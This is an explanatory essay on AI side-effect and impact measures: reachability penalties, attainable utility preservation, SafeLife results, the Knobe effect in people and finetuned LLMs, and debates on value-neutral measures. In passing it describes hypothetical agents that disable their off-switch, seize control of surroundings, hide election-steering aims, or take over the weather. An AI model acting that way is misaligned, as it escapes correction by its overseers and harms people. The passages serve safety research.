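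By late 2026, engineers had learned to translate some of a model's internal activity into text, though not reliably. They still did not have a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

Krakovna had a less ambitious hope, that training agents to act in ways people can understand might discourage them from working through butterfly effects. If an AI serves Charlie apricots when Charlie wants biscuits, and its real reason is to affect the election, the choice makes little sense as a breakfast, and a person can ask about it. She wasn't sure this would work. It would at least be easier with breakfast than with a departure time, since a drone that leaves at 9:14 instead of 9:15 doesn't look suspicious.

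### The chairman and the environment

If a designer asks people whether a system caused something on purpose, their answers may depend on whether the effect was good or bad. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found this pattern in people's judgments of one another in 2003. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a company chairman approves a plan that will raise profits, saying that he cares only about profit. In one story the plan will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help the environment. The chairman's attitude seems the same in both, but 82 per cent of those who read about the harm said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally.

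Most later studies have found the same pattern, now known as the Knobe effect. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the two stories to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found a wider gap, 90.5 per cent against 7.5. On a scale from 1 to 6, respondents rated the chairman's blame for the harm at 5.2 on average and his praise for the benefit at 2.4.

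One exception is an Iranian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect"), which tested 16 scenarios on 416 students and found the asymmetry in none of the scenarios. Only 26 students read each scenario, so the study could easily have missed a modest gap, but it should have detected one as wide as Knobe's. The effect may depend more on the story or the population than the German figures suggest.

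Researchers disagree about the cause. Knobe thinks the ordinary concept of acting intentionally is partly moral, so that people cannot apply it without judging the outcome. Others, including Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman, think people form beliefs about the chairman's attitudes. Going ahead despite a warning of harm may suggest an attitude that accepting an incidental benefit does not. Researchers also disagree about whether people who answer this way are making a mistake.

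Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude that there is almost certainly no single true explanation of the effect, because some people don't show it and its strength varies between groups. The gap was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans, and about 11 points larger among managers than among other people. I don't think the conclusion follows. If moral disapproval drives the answers, and some groups disapprove of polluting more than others, a single process would produce different gaps in different groups.

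The worry about double effect is that its reasoning may be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which someone diverts a runaway trolley to save a rare wildflower, killing a workman on the other track. People may be more willing to say that this person intended the death than that someone who diverted the trolley to save five lives did, though the death plays the same part in both plans. If people call a death intended because they already think the act was wrong, they can't use the intention to explain why it was wrong.

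The Knobe effect is less of a problem for the storm test. The chairman's plan doesn't depend on what happens to the environment in either story. If the expected harm or benefit had failed to appear, he would have done nothing to bring it about, so by this test he aimed at neither. Knobe's finding is a reason not to let people's use of the word "intentionally" decide what an AI system was aiming at. If a cooling system knowingly shifted a storm, people might call the shift deliberate when the storm hit a city and accidental when it ended a drought.

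### Asking a language model instead

A designer who can't have a panel of people judge every action might ask a language model instead. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested three small open models for the Knobe effect, before and after finetuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates how intentionally he caused the deaths from 0 to 10, and the researchers collected 283 ratings for each scenario.

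The table gives the average rating for harmful effects minus the average for helpful ones.

| Model | Before finetuning | After finetuning | After finetuning, with one layer patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

In an earlier study with 22 people and 20 of the scenarios, the gap was 3.15. A larger Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, had a gap of 6.07 after finetuning, nearly twice the human figure.

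Raimondi and colleagues infer that finetuning gives the models a human bias. Another explanation is that the models were poor at the task before finetuning. A model that has not learned to answer questions may give everything middling ratings and so show no gap of any kind. The average ratings before finetuning were between 3.6 and 5.6 for both harmful and helpful effects, which fits either explanation.

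The researchers patched a layer by replacing the finetuned model's internal activity there with that of the earlier version. With the best choice of layer, this removed the gap and changed average scores on four standard tests by only about one percentage point. They take this as evidence that the bias is located in particular layers. But the activity at any layer depends on all the layers before it, so the patched model is in effect the old model up to that point. It is therefore not surprising that a late enough patch brings back the old model's answers.

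Whatever the cause, these finetuned models rate a harmful effect as more intentional than a helpful one when the person in the story cares about neither. If a designer used such a model to decide which storms a system caused on purpose, the measure would include human values the designer never wrote down, and so would no longer be value-neutral. The designer may welcome this, since the model would more readily rate a hurricane as intentional than it would rain.

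### Damage that nobody aimed at

Suppose someone solves all these problems and builds a reliable detector of aims. It would still not flag the robot that breaks the vase, because the robot's aim is to cross the room. The robot would have taken the same path if someone had moved the vase out of the way.

Krakovna told Filan that many catastrophic outcomes from AI could be seen as side effects in this way, and gave the well-known example of a system that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth into paperclips. The system uses the Earth as material, but its goal doesn't take into account whether anyone lives there.

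Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why indifference can do so much harm. If a system optimises a function of several variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

Suppose a system cools a data centre by diverting water from a river that carries 50 cubic metres a second, and each cubic metre it diverts cools the building by another hundredth of a degree. If the system's score depends only on temperature, it will take all 50, emptying the river for half a degree of cooling. This kills any fish in the river, but the system would do the same if there were none, so it isn't aiming at their deaths.

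In a counterpart to the deliberate hurricane, a system cools data centres by releasing their heat into the sea along a coast, where the warmer water strengthens passing hurricanes. The system can predict this, but its plan would work equally well if no hurricane came. A penalty that applied only to storms the system was trying to cause would be zero, even if the storms flooded cities.

Taylor and colleagues' rule would cover the warm water, because the heat enters the sea whether or not the data centre stays cool, but it would not cover the drone's disturbance of the air. Defenders of double effect can also condemn the system, since they require a serious enough reason for permitting a foreseen harm and a search for gentler methods. But to apply that requirement, somebody has to say how much flooding a cooler data centre is worth.

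## Measuring by lost options and changed power

An impact measure could ignore an agent's aims and measure which options its action removes. If an agent causes a hurricane that flattens a town hall, nobody can hold a meeting there, whatever the agent intended. Breaking a vase rules out every later arrangement of the room in which the vase is whole, but walking around it leaves them all possible. By this standard, a ruined city is a great loss, while different weather next year hardly seems like a loss at all.

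Between 2018 and 2020, researchers built three closely related measures on this idea. Krakovna said in her AXRP interview that she would be surprised if the best possible impact measure did not include the idea in some way.

### Counting the states within reach

Krakovna and colleagues start by defining how reachable one state y is from another state x:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, "max" means that it takes the best route, and E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the probability of ever reaching y.

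Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of them, and s and s′ are again the actual state and the baseline. The sum runs over every state x in S. Taking the maximum with 0 stops gains from cancelling losses.

Krakovna and colleagues work through an example of a room with two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. The baseline is the room with both vases whole, and γ is 1. Suppose the agent breaks the first vase.

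| State x | Reachability from the baseline | Reachability after the breakage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vases whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second broken | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The relative reachability penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If the agent breaks both vases, it can reach only the last state, and the penalty rises to 0.75. An older kind of penalty, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, is 1 in both cases. That penalty gives an agent whose task requires one irreversible step, such as breaking an egg for an omelette, no further reason to avoid other irreversible damage.

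The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the measure can nearly saturate without any chaos. In a room with many vases, breaking k of them leaves only one in 2ᵏ states reachable, so the penalty is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The first broken vase adds 0.5, ten bring the penalty to 0.999, and the next ninety together add less than 0.001. A designer could avoid this by averaging over simpler goals, such as "vase 7 is whole", so that each of a hundred vases counts for a hundredth.

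### Tasks that might come later

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, asked why anyone minds about the vase in the first place. Their answer was that somebody may want to do something else in the same room afterwards, such as putting flowers in it. They therefore reward the agent for remaining able to carry out an unknown future task:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

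Each future task i is to reach some goal state. F(i) is the probability of that task, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps from s to its goal, Vᵢ(s) is the value the agent can expect from it, and β is the weight of future tasks relative to the current one. D(s) is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise, because the method treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. In the two-vase room, with γ = 1 and all four goals equally likely, the sum at the end of the task is 1 if both vases are whole and 0.5 if one is broken, so the loss is 0.5, as before.

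If a person is about to eat a plate of sushi, this reward gives the agent a reason to take the plate away, because eating the sushi would make every future task involving it impossible. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. By their definition, an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with no task to do, it could get more reward by departing from the baseline than by following it.

To remove the incentive, they imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline so far. Both agents then attempt the same future task, and the real agent earns its reward only once both have reached the goal:

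Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

The reference agent let the person eat the sushi, so it can never reach a goal that involves the sushi. The real agent therefore gains nothing by saving the plate. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in any world without chance events. In such a world, the method also gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability, which they had proposed on intuition.

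### Changes in what an agent could achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, compare goals of any kind instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each of which scores what happens by its own standard. For each one, the Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) measures, as Filan explains on AXRP, how well the agent can achieve that goal if it takes action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are

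Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the task score and λ is the penalty's weight. Dividing by Scale turns the penalty into a fraction of what the agent could achieve by waiting. The method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP).

The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. If the operators are about to switch an agent off, disabling the switch would leave it far more able to achieve almost any goal than doing nothing would, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. AUP therefore measures changed power as well as lost options, where power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hinder an agent from making changes people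 would welcome.

### Boxes, sushi and vases

Researchers first tried these measures in gridworlds, small grids of squares that an agent moves through one step at a time. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes under each combination of baseline and deviation measure. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour.

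The box world comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it but can't restore the exact starting position. The older penalty scored 0 with every baseline, because both routes are irreversible. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

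The other two worlds tested the baseline. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person while the agent heads for an unrelated goal. With the starting state as the baseline, both of the newer measures made the agent take the dish off the belt, for a score of 0. With a do-nothing baseline, they scored close to 1. In the vase world, the agent earned 50 points for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With a do-nothing baseline and discounting, an agent penalized by relative reachability saved the vase, collected the points and then put it back on the belt, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A stepwise baseline, which restarts from the current state at each step, prevented the agent from putting the vase back.

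These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that did best by the designer's true standard. A designer facing unknown side effects could not calculate that standard.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds of their own, using 30 random auxiliary reward functions. The full version of AUP passed all five. Relative reachability failed two, one with an off-switch and one with a vase on a belt, though they expected it to pass with their baseline and a penalty on gains. In the crate world, their version of the box test, AUP needed as few as five random functions to pass. They took this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. The result may also reflect how little a gridworld contains, since a stuck crate interferes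 with a large share of what an agent could do there.

The 2020 tests of the future-tasks approach included a vase on the shortest path and puzzles in which the agent collects coins among boxes. The table gives the average number of undesired acts per episode.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
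| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The dashes mean the exact method ran out of memory at three boxes. The neural network could handle that puzzle, but its agent still spoiled about one box in three.

### Weather that never comes back

A gridworld has so few states that an agent can list them all. Filan asked Krakovna what would happen if reachability in the real world meant returning every air molecule to its earlier position.

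Suppose S consists of exact physical states. If the agent does nothing, it could still bring about some exact futures. Once it has flapped a wing, the air follows a different course, and reaching any of those futures would require putting every molecule back where it would have been. No agent can do this, so the wingbeat makes every state the agent could have reached unreachable. A deliberate hurricane cannot make any more of them unreachable, so relative reachability over exact states saturates, just as summed distances do. *SafeLife 1.0* mentions the same difficulty for much simpler random worlds, where "nearly all visited states are unique".

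The designer has to group the states first. Krakovna and colleagues offer a softer version of grouping, which gives the agent partial credit of e^(−δ) for reaching a state at distance δ from the target. The credit is 0.90 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.00005 at a distance of 10. Someone still has to choose what δ measures. If it measures the positions of air molecules, the credit is almost zero after any action, but if it counts standing buildings, the air doesn't affect the credit. Krakovna told Filan that she wanted the coarsest description that still captures the differences people care about, which raises the question of whether choosing the options needs human values.

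Suppose the designer uses two groups, depending on whether a certain city is standing or ruined at the end of next year. As before, the city has a 2 per cent chance of a major hurricane, and steering raises this to 90 per cent. Assume that such a storm would ruin the city and that the agent can't affect the city in any other way. "Standing" then has a reachability of 0.98 if the agent does nothing, 0.98 after a wingbeat and 0.10 after steering. The penalty is 0 for the wingbeat and 0.88/2, or 0.44, for the steered storm. These penalties match both of Filan's verdicts, but reachability is now a probability, so the measure depends on the agent's ignorance much as Armstrong and Levinstein's does.

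### An agent that considers only its own abilities

Turner expected AUP to avoid butterfly effects without any such grouping. In his example, an agent in a maze somehow causes a tornado in the east if it goes north and a volcanic eruption in the west if it goes south. To measure the agent's effects on the world, we would have to decide which of these disasters it is responsible for. An AUP agent only has to estimate how well it could pursue its goals after each step, and a tornado it knows nothing about does not change that estimate. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner argues that talking about side effects presupposes both a goal, relative to which some effects are "side" ones, and a way of dividing the world into separate effects.

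AUP also depends partly on the agent's ignorance here, but it would do better than a comparison of probabilities even if the agent could forecast everything. Suppose a delivery drone knows that its departure time will decide where next year's storms go. If its auxiliary goal is to deliver parcels, a moved storm might ground it for two days it would otherwise have flown, changing its yearly total by about half a per cent.

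Random goals can make the penalty even smaller. Suppose each auxiliary goal gives every exact state of the world a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent can reach a thousand states. The best of them will score about 0.999. After a wingbeat, the agent can reach a thousand entirely different states, but the best will still score about 0.999. The AUP penalty is therefore close to zero, whereas the relative reachability penalty over the same states would be at its maximum.

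Unfortunately, the same is true if the agent replaces a city with rubble that it can arrange in just as many ways, so a measure that tracks only how many options remain can treat the city and its ruins as equivalent. Krakovna and colleagues similarly criticised empowerment, an older measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. If an action destroys one option and creates another, the amount of control can stay the same, and the loss goes unpenalized. A measure that tracks exactly which options disappear would register the loss, but it will saturate in chaotic weather.

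### A city the agent does not need

A designer could choose the auxiliary goals instead of drawing them at random. Suppose a system has three: running an inland data centre, stacking pallets in a warehouse and delivering parcels. The figures below are invented Q-values for these goals, in that order.

| Action | Abilities if it does nothing | Abilities if it acts | Penalty divided by Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
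| Fly a drone | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| Acquire aircraft that can steer storms | 10, 10, 10 | 15, 12, 13 | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| Use them to wreck a distant city | 15, 12, 13 | 15, 12, 13 | 0 |
| Use them to wreck the city with the warehouse | 15, 12, 13 | 15, 2, 13 | 10/40 = 0.25 |

The system incurs a penalty for getting the aircraft but none for wrecking a city it has no use for. If its operators had given it the aircraft, it could send the hurricane without penalty.

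Turner's defence starts from his conjecture that badly chosen goals tend to end in catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to gain power. If so, an agent that gains little power should have little reason to hurt anyone. This argument covers a system that would destroy a city to seize its resources. It also covers Yudkowsky's machines that take over the weather between tasks, since control of the weather would help with many goals. But it does not cover the system that sends hurricanes to industrial countries to make its data centre slightly easier to cool, because that system needs no more power than it already has.

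The gap arises because AUP uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's, and people depend on things that a data centre does not. Relative reachability can avoid this gap if its list of states includes "the city is standing". The agent could have reached that state by doing nothing, so it loses the state even if it has no use for the city. A designer can likewise add an auxiliary goal involving the city to AUP, but both fixes require someone to have thought of cities in advance.

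### One possible future or the average

The proof that future tasks cause no interference fails when outcomes depend on chance. Krakovna and colleagues explain why with an example in which a person has a 10 per cent chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the person, nor should it break the vase itself in the other 90 per cent of cases.

The designer can compare the outcome with either the average of everything that might have happened without the agent or one particular run of events. Suppose the only future task is to put flowers in the vase, and the penalty is the agent's loss of ability to do so.

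| What happens | Penalty against the average | Penalty against the same run |
|---|---|---|
| The person breaks the vase and the agent stands by | 0.9 | 0 |
| The agent stops the person | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody comes and the vase stays whole | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody comes and the agent breaks the vase | 0.9 | 1 |

Comparing against the average gives the agent an incentive to interfere, because it can lower its penalty by 0.9 by stopping the person. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare against the same run, which gives it no such incentive. In a simulation, a programmer can do this by reusing the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its chance events, but the researchers did not know how anyone could do it in the real world.

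This is a small version of the butterfly problem, except that with the weather, comparing against the particular run gives the wrong answer. If a drone flies and a hurricane then strikes a city that would have escaped on the run without the flight, the drone counts as having destroyed the city, just as if it had steered the storm. Reusing the seed does not help, because the flight alters where the storms go even with everything else in the atmosphere fixed. Comparing against the average gives the flight no penalty, but it also means that an agent watching a natural hurricane approach the city will lose 0.98 unless it turns the storm away. The same incentive that would lead the agent to save the city would also make it take the sushi. Krakovna warned, in a note added to the AXRP interview, that an agent with such an incentive might seize control of its surroundings to keep them stable and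 to prevent people from eliminating options.

The room and the weather need different treatment because the agent's movements affect every storm of the following year but do not affect whether the person walks in, at least not that afternoon.

AUP's stepwise baseline comes close to handling both problems when it is averaged over what might happen next. Once the person is reaching for the vase, or the natural storm is nearing the city, the baseline already includes the damage, so the agent isn't penalized for doing nothing. A drone's flight isn't penalized either, because it leaves the averages unchanged.

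The drawback is that an agent's own earlier acts also become part of what will happen anyway. An agent going shopping has to open the front door. It is penalized at that moment for whatever the wind will do to the house, whether or not it later shuts the door. Once the door is open, the damage is the default, so the agent gains nothing by going back to shut it. Because of this example, Krakovna gave up the stepwise baseline she had favoured in 2018 and returned to comparing with inaction from the start. She told Filan that she was not satisfied with that baseline either. A world in which the agent never acted becomes less relevant the longer the agent has been running, and after a few months even the storms in that world are different.

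### SafeLife and patterns that regrow

*SafeLife 1.0* uses the average. Its simulated world follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent can move around the grid and add or remove living cells. Some levels contain fragile green patterns that do not recover from damage. Others contain "spawners", which keep creating yellow cells at random, so the yellow patterns keep changing and soon regrow if the agent walks through them.

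To score side effects, the designers run the simulation for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, and do the same for a copy of the level in which the agent never acted. For each type of cell, they map how often it occupied each square in each run. They then compare the two maps using the earth-mover distance, which is the least work needed to turn one map into the other by moving material between squares. Two yellow patches with the same average density score as nearly the same, even if they never match at any single moment. With 1,000 samples, a deviation of about 0.1 remains even for patches the agent never touched. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so 100,000 samples would reduce it to about 0.01.

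A wingbeat is like a step through a yellow pattern. A steered hurricane leaves the long-run distribution of storms much the same, but a ruined city, like a green pattern, does not grow back by itself. The SafeLife score would therefore distinguish Filan's cases, provided that the map includes the city. It would do worse if people rebuilt the city quickly, because the score would then be low no matter how many people had died.

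The designers trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, then tested them on 100 fixed levels of each type. The table shows the results for removing unwanted patterns, with each figure as a fraction of its maximum.

| Level and penalty weight | Task performance | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spawners, 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
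| No spawners, 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| No spawners, 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | – |
| Spawners, 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Spawners, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

In the levels with spawners, the penalty made the agents destroy the yellow patterns as fast as they grew, to return the board to its starting state. This is a small version of taking control of the weather. The result is evidence against the starting-state baseline more than against measures of lost options, which these agents did not use.

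Turner and two colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Random reward functions would have taken far too long to learn there, so they used a single auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network on data from random exploration to compress the agent's observations into one number. The agent then had to preserve its ability to maximize that number. In 2021, Krakovna called the SafeLife results encouraging and said it was the most complex environment in which anyone had tested impact measures. She still wanted to see an agent cross a realistic room without breaking the vases.

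### From penalties to tests of language models

Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, brought together his work on AUP. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* kept AUP's comparison between an action and a cautious default but allowed any scoring function in place of the Q-values, so a designer can use the method without measuring options or power.

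Other researchers now cite these penalties as forerunners of work on agents built from language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that work on such agents has mostly focused on detecting risky behaviour in tests. ToolEmu, for example, uses a language model to imitate the real tools, so that dangerous actions do no damage. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether an agent will give up fuel to avoid killing animals when its instructions do not mention harming them. It contrasts this with SafeLife, which records what an agent destroys but not what the agent would give up to avoid destroying it. The agents in *HarvestBench* have to notice the harm for themselves, but its designers had already decided that killing animals counts as harm.

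## Sorting effects by what people care about

*HarvestBench* could record harm to animals only because it was built on the judgment that killing animals is harmful. Each measure that gave the right answer in Filan's two cases also depended on a judgment someone had already made. Counting hurricanes worked once someone had drawn boundaries around the industrial countries. Comparing probabilities worked if the list of variables included a city, and counting lost options worked if "the city is standing" was one of the options. Knobe found that even judgments about aim vary with whether people like the outcome. So perhaps, as Filan suggests, the hurricane differs from the butterfly because people care about the hurricane's effects and hardly at all about the butterfly's.

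Put that simply, the suggestion fails. People care a great deal about hurricanes that destroy cities, and a wingbeat may lead to one. A better version counts an effect against an agent to the extent that the agent's action changes what people should expect to happen to the things they care about:

impact = Σ wᵢ · | E[Vᵢ | act] − E[Vᵢ | no act] |

Each Vᵢ is some feature of the world, E is its expected value, and the weight wᵢ is how much people care about it. Suppose one feature is whether a hurricane ruins a certain city next year, with a weight of 1,000, and the other is whether a hurricane crosses a certain empty stretch of ocean, with a weight of 0. Each event has a 2 per cent chance.

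| Action | Change in the city's risk | Change in the ocean's risk | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A butterfly flaps its wings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An agent steers a storm across the ocean | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| An agent steers a storm into the city | 0.88 | 0 | 880 |

Foresight distinguishes the wingbeat from both steered storms, which differ from each other only in the weights. On this view Filan was partly right, because what people care about is needed to explain the difference between his cases but doesn't explain all of it.

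### Objective, safe and useful

Krakovna doubted that a value-neutral measure could be useful. She added on AXRP that neutrality was not very important, because a designer can put human preferences into a measure through the description of the world and the weights on different options. In the formula above, these are the choice of each Vᵢ and the size of each wᵢ.

In an earlier online discussion, she had explained that without such choices, things nobody cares about, such as convection currents and the positions of air molecules, would dominate the measure. A designer could hide the molecules by limiting the agent's senses to what people can perceive, but this would also hide a poisonous gas.

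Krakovna credited the general point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who had made it while discussing attainable utility preservation (AUP), Turner's method of penalizing changes in what an agent could achieve. Shah thought it was hard for an impact measure to be objective, safe, and useful all at once. By objective, he meant that it didn't depend on human values, and by safe, that it prevented every catastrophe. By useful, he meant at least that an AI system could still do most of what people already used AI for.

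Meeting two of these is easy. Suppose that no plan can earn more than 1 point for its task, and that doing nothing earns 0. Shah pointed out that a flat penalty of 1.01 on everything except doing nothing is objective and safe, but the best plan then earns at most −0.01, so the agent never acts. A penalty of zero is objective and leaves the agent as useful as before, but it prevents nothing.

To show why the three conflict, Shah used AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at games highly enough, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. An objective measure has to give the program the same score whatever people value. A score high enough to stop AlphaGo would block a harmless program in the actual world, while a lower score would fail to prevent the catastrophe in the other world. The same problem arises for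 almost any useful act, because nearly all such acts would be disasters under some possible set of values.

Turner replied that people can still switch off a program that wins at Go, and that a single defeat does not ruin human goals forever. He asked for an example of a terrible outcome with a low objective impact and said he had yet to see one. Another participant came close, suggesting that increasingly powerful AI systems might make the world change so quickly that people lose control over where it is heading. But people build these systems to change the world, so a future that goes wrong in this way need not involve more change than one that goes well.

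Shah acknowledged that he hadn't proved his claim, and Turner's reply exposes a gap in it. A measure has to be safe only for people as they are, not for every creature that might have existed. A formula that never mentions people could therefore happen to match their concerns. But a designer could find out whether it does only by testing it on cases like Filan's, where people already know which answer they want. A designer who keeps only the formulas that pass is using human values to choose the measure, even if none of those values appears in the formula.

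The off-switch also gives AUP some information about values. An agent that is switched off can achieve very little, so AUP penalizes actions that would change the chance that people switch it off. People would probably switch off a system that wrecked a city, but not one that moved a storm about over an empty ocean. Shah liked this feature, but he noted that the more a measure relies on approval, the less neutral it is. The feature also works only if people find out what the system is doing in time to object. Turner later gave up his own list of requirements for an impact measure, which had included neutrality, and said that Shah's three were about right.

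### A bucket beside a pool

Shah's example involves people with very odd values, but *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) needs only an ordinary person and a bucket. A robot has to wade through a shallow pool to reach its destination, and a bucket of water stands at the edge. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The quickest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. The question is whether anyone can then undo the change.

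| What the water is for | What would undo the kick | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Dipping the bucket into the pool | Easy |
| An industrial process that needs this balance of salts | Mixing the salts again | Hard |
| A keepsake, because it comes from a late husband's last bath | Recovering the same molecules | Impossible |

The kick and the splash are the same in every row, so a measure based only on the robot, the bucket and the pool gives every row the same score. That score will be wrong for at least one of the owners.

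Sometimes the robot has to kick the bucket out of its way instead of going round it. Turner thought there was no real risk in leaving the bucket alone, and that the purpose of AUP was to stop an agent from taking power away from people. Armstrong replied that nearly every action does irreparable damage by somebody's possible standards, so a robot that avoided all such damage would never move. In the same discussion, Krakovna gave the example of a robot running to put out a fire at the other end of the pool. She suggested giving the impact penalty a low weight in that case, but whoever sets the weight is judging that the fire matters more than the water.

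On AXRP, Krakovna said she wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example. One possible objection, that the third owner's attachment is too unusual for any machine to be expected to guess, supports Armstrong's case. If nobody can guess the attachment from the water, the water doesn't contain the information.

Michael Cohen, another participant in the discussion, proposed a way to get most of the right answers without asking what anyone wants. For most goals, losing the water sets an agent back by roughly what it costs to make more. A measure based on such losses would protect an expensive mixture of salts more than a cheap one. This works for the industrial water but would barely protect the keepsake, because used bathwater costs almost nothing to make.

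A defender of neutral measures could point out that the three situations differ physically. The widow's brain is in a different state from that of someone who has forgotten the bucket exists, and a detailed enough measure could reflect the difference. But using her brain state to determine whether the water matters is an indirect way of learning her preferences.

### Two storms of equal force

The point about the bucket also applies to hurricanes. Suppose an agent steers two hurricanes with the same wind speed, rainfall and size, using the same method and with the same confidence about where each will go. One crosses open sea and the other crosses a city. Any measure based only on wind, pressure, energy or the agent's confidence gives both storms the same score. To distinguish them, a measure has to account for what lies beneath them.

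To sort effects by what people care about, a designer has to count the inhabitants as well as the broken buildings. Suppose the second storm crosses an abandoned city that a demolition company is due to flatten the following week. The wind knocks down as many walls as it would in an inhabited city, but it saves the company some work. A count of broken buildings would not distinguish this storm from one that ruins an inhabited city.

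Inhabitants are physical objects, and a computer can count them. But a square kilometre of city differs from one of sea in countless other ways, such as how much salt and plankton each contains. Physics doesn't determine which of these differences to count, so a designer chooses to count the people because they matter.

A general physical quantity might separate the effects people care about from the rest, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Donald Hobson, replying to Armstrong, suggested energy. Under his rule, a robot must not knowingly affect large amounts of energy. It may shuffle an already well-shuffled pack of cards, even if their order will turn out to have huge consequences. It may also ignore the chaotic effects of its movements on the weather, because it is as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one. But if it discovers that a particular elbow movement would set off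 a hurricane, it must not make that movement.

Hobson's rule matches both of Filan's verdicts and explains some of the bucket cases. If the water is going to a nuclear reactor that will explode unless the salts are right, the spill has an enormous effect on energy. But the rule doesn't explain the case of Armstrong's third owner, and it can't distinguish the two storms, which contain the same amount of energy. It would even forbid a robot from steering a hurricane away from a city and out to sea.

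Energy is also a poor guide to harms that result from what someone believes. In an example from the talk *Epistemic Side Effects*, someone tells a driver to turn right. The driver wrongly assumes that the speaker has checked for cyclists, turns, and kills one. Giving the instruction takes almost no energy, and the car uses about the same amount of energy to turn whether or not a cyclist is there.

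Destroyed order sounds closer to what a hurricane does to a city. Physicists measure disorder by entropy, k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale and k is about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Suppose the ruins consist of a trillion pieces, each of which could have landed in any of 10³⁰ positions. The disorder in how the pieces lie is then

10¹² × k × ln(10³⁰) ≈ 10⁻⁹ joules per kelvin

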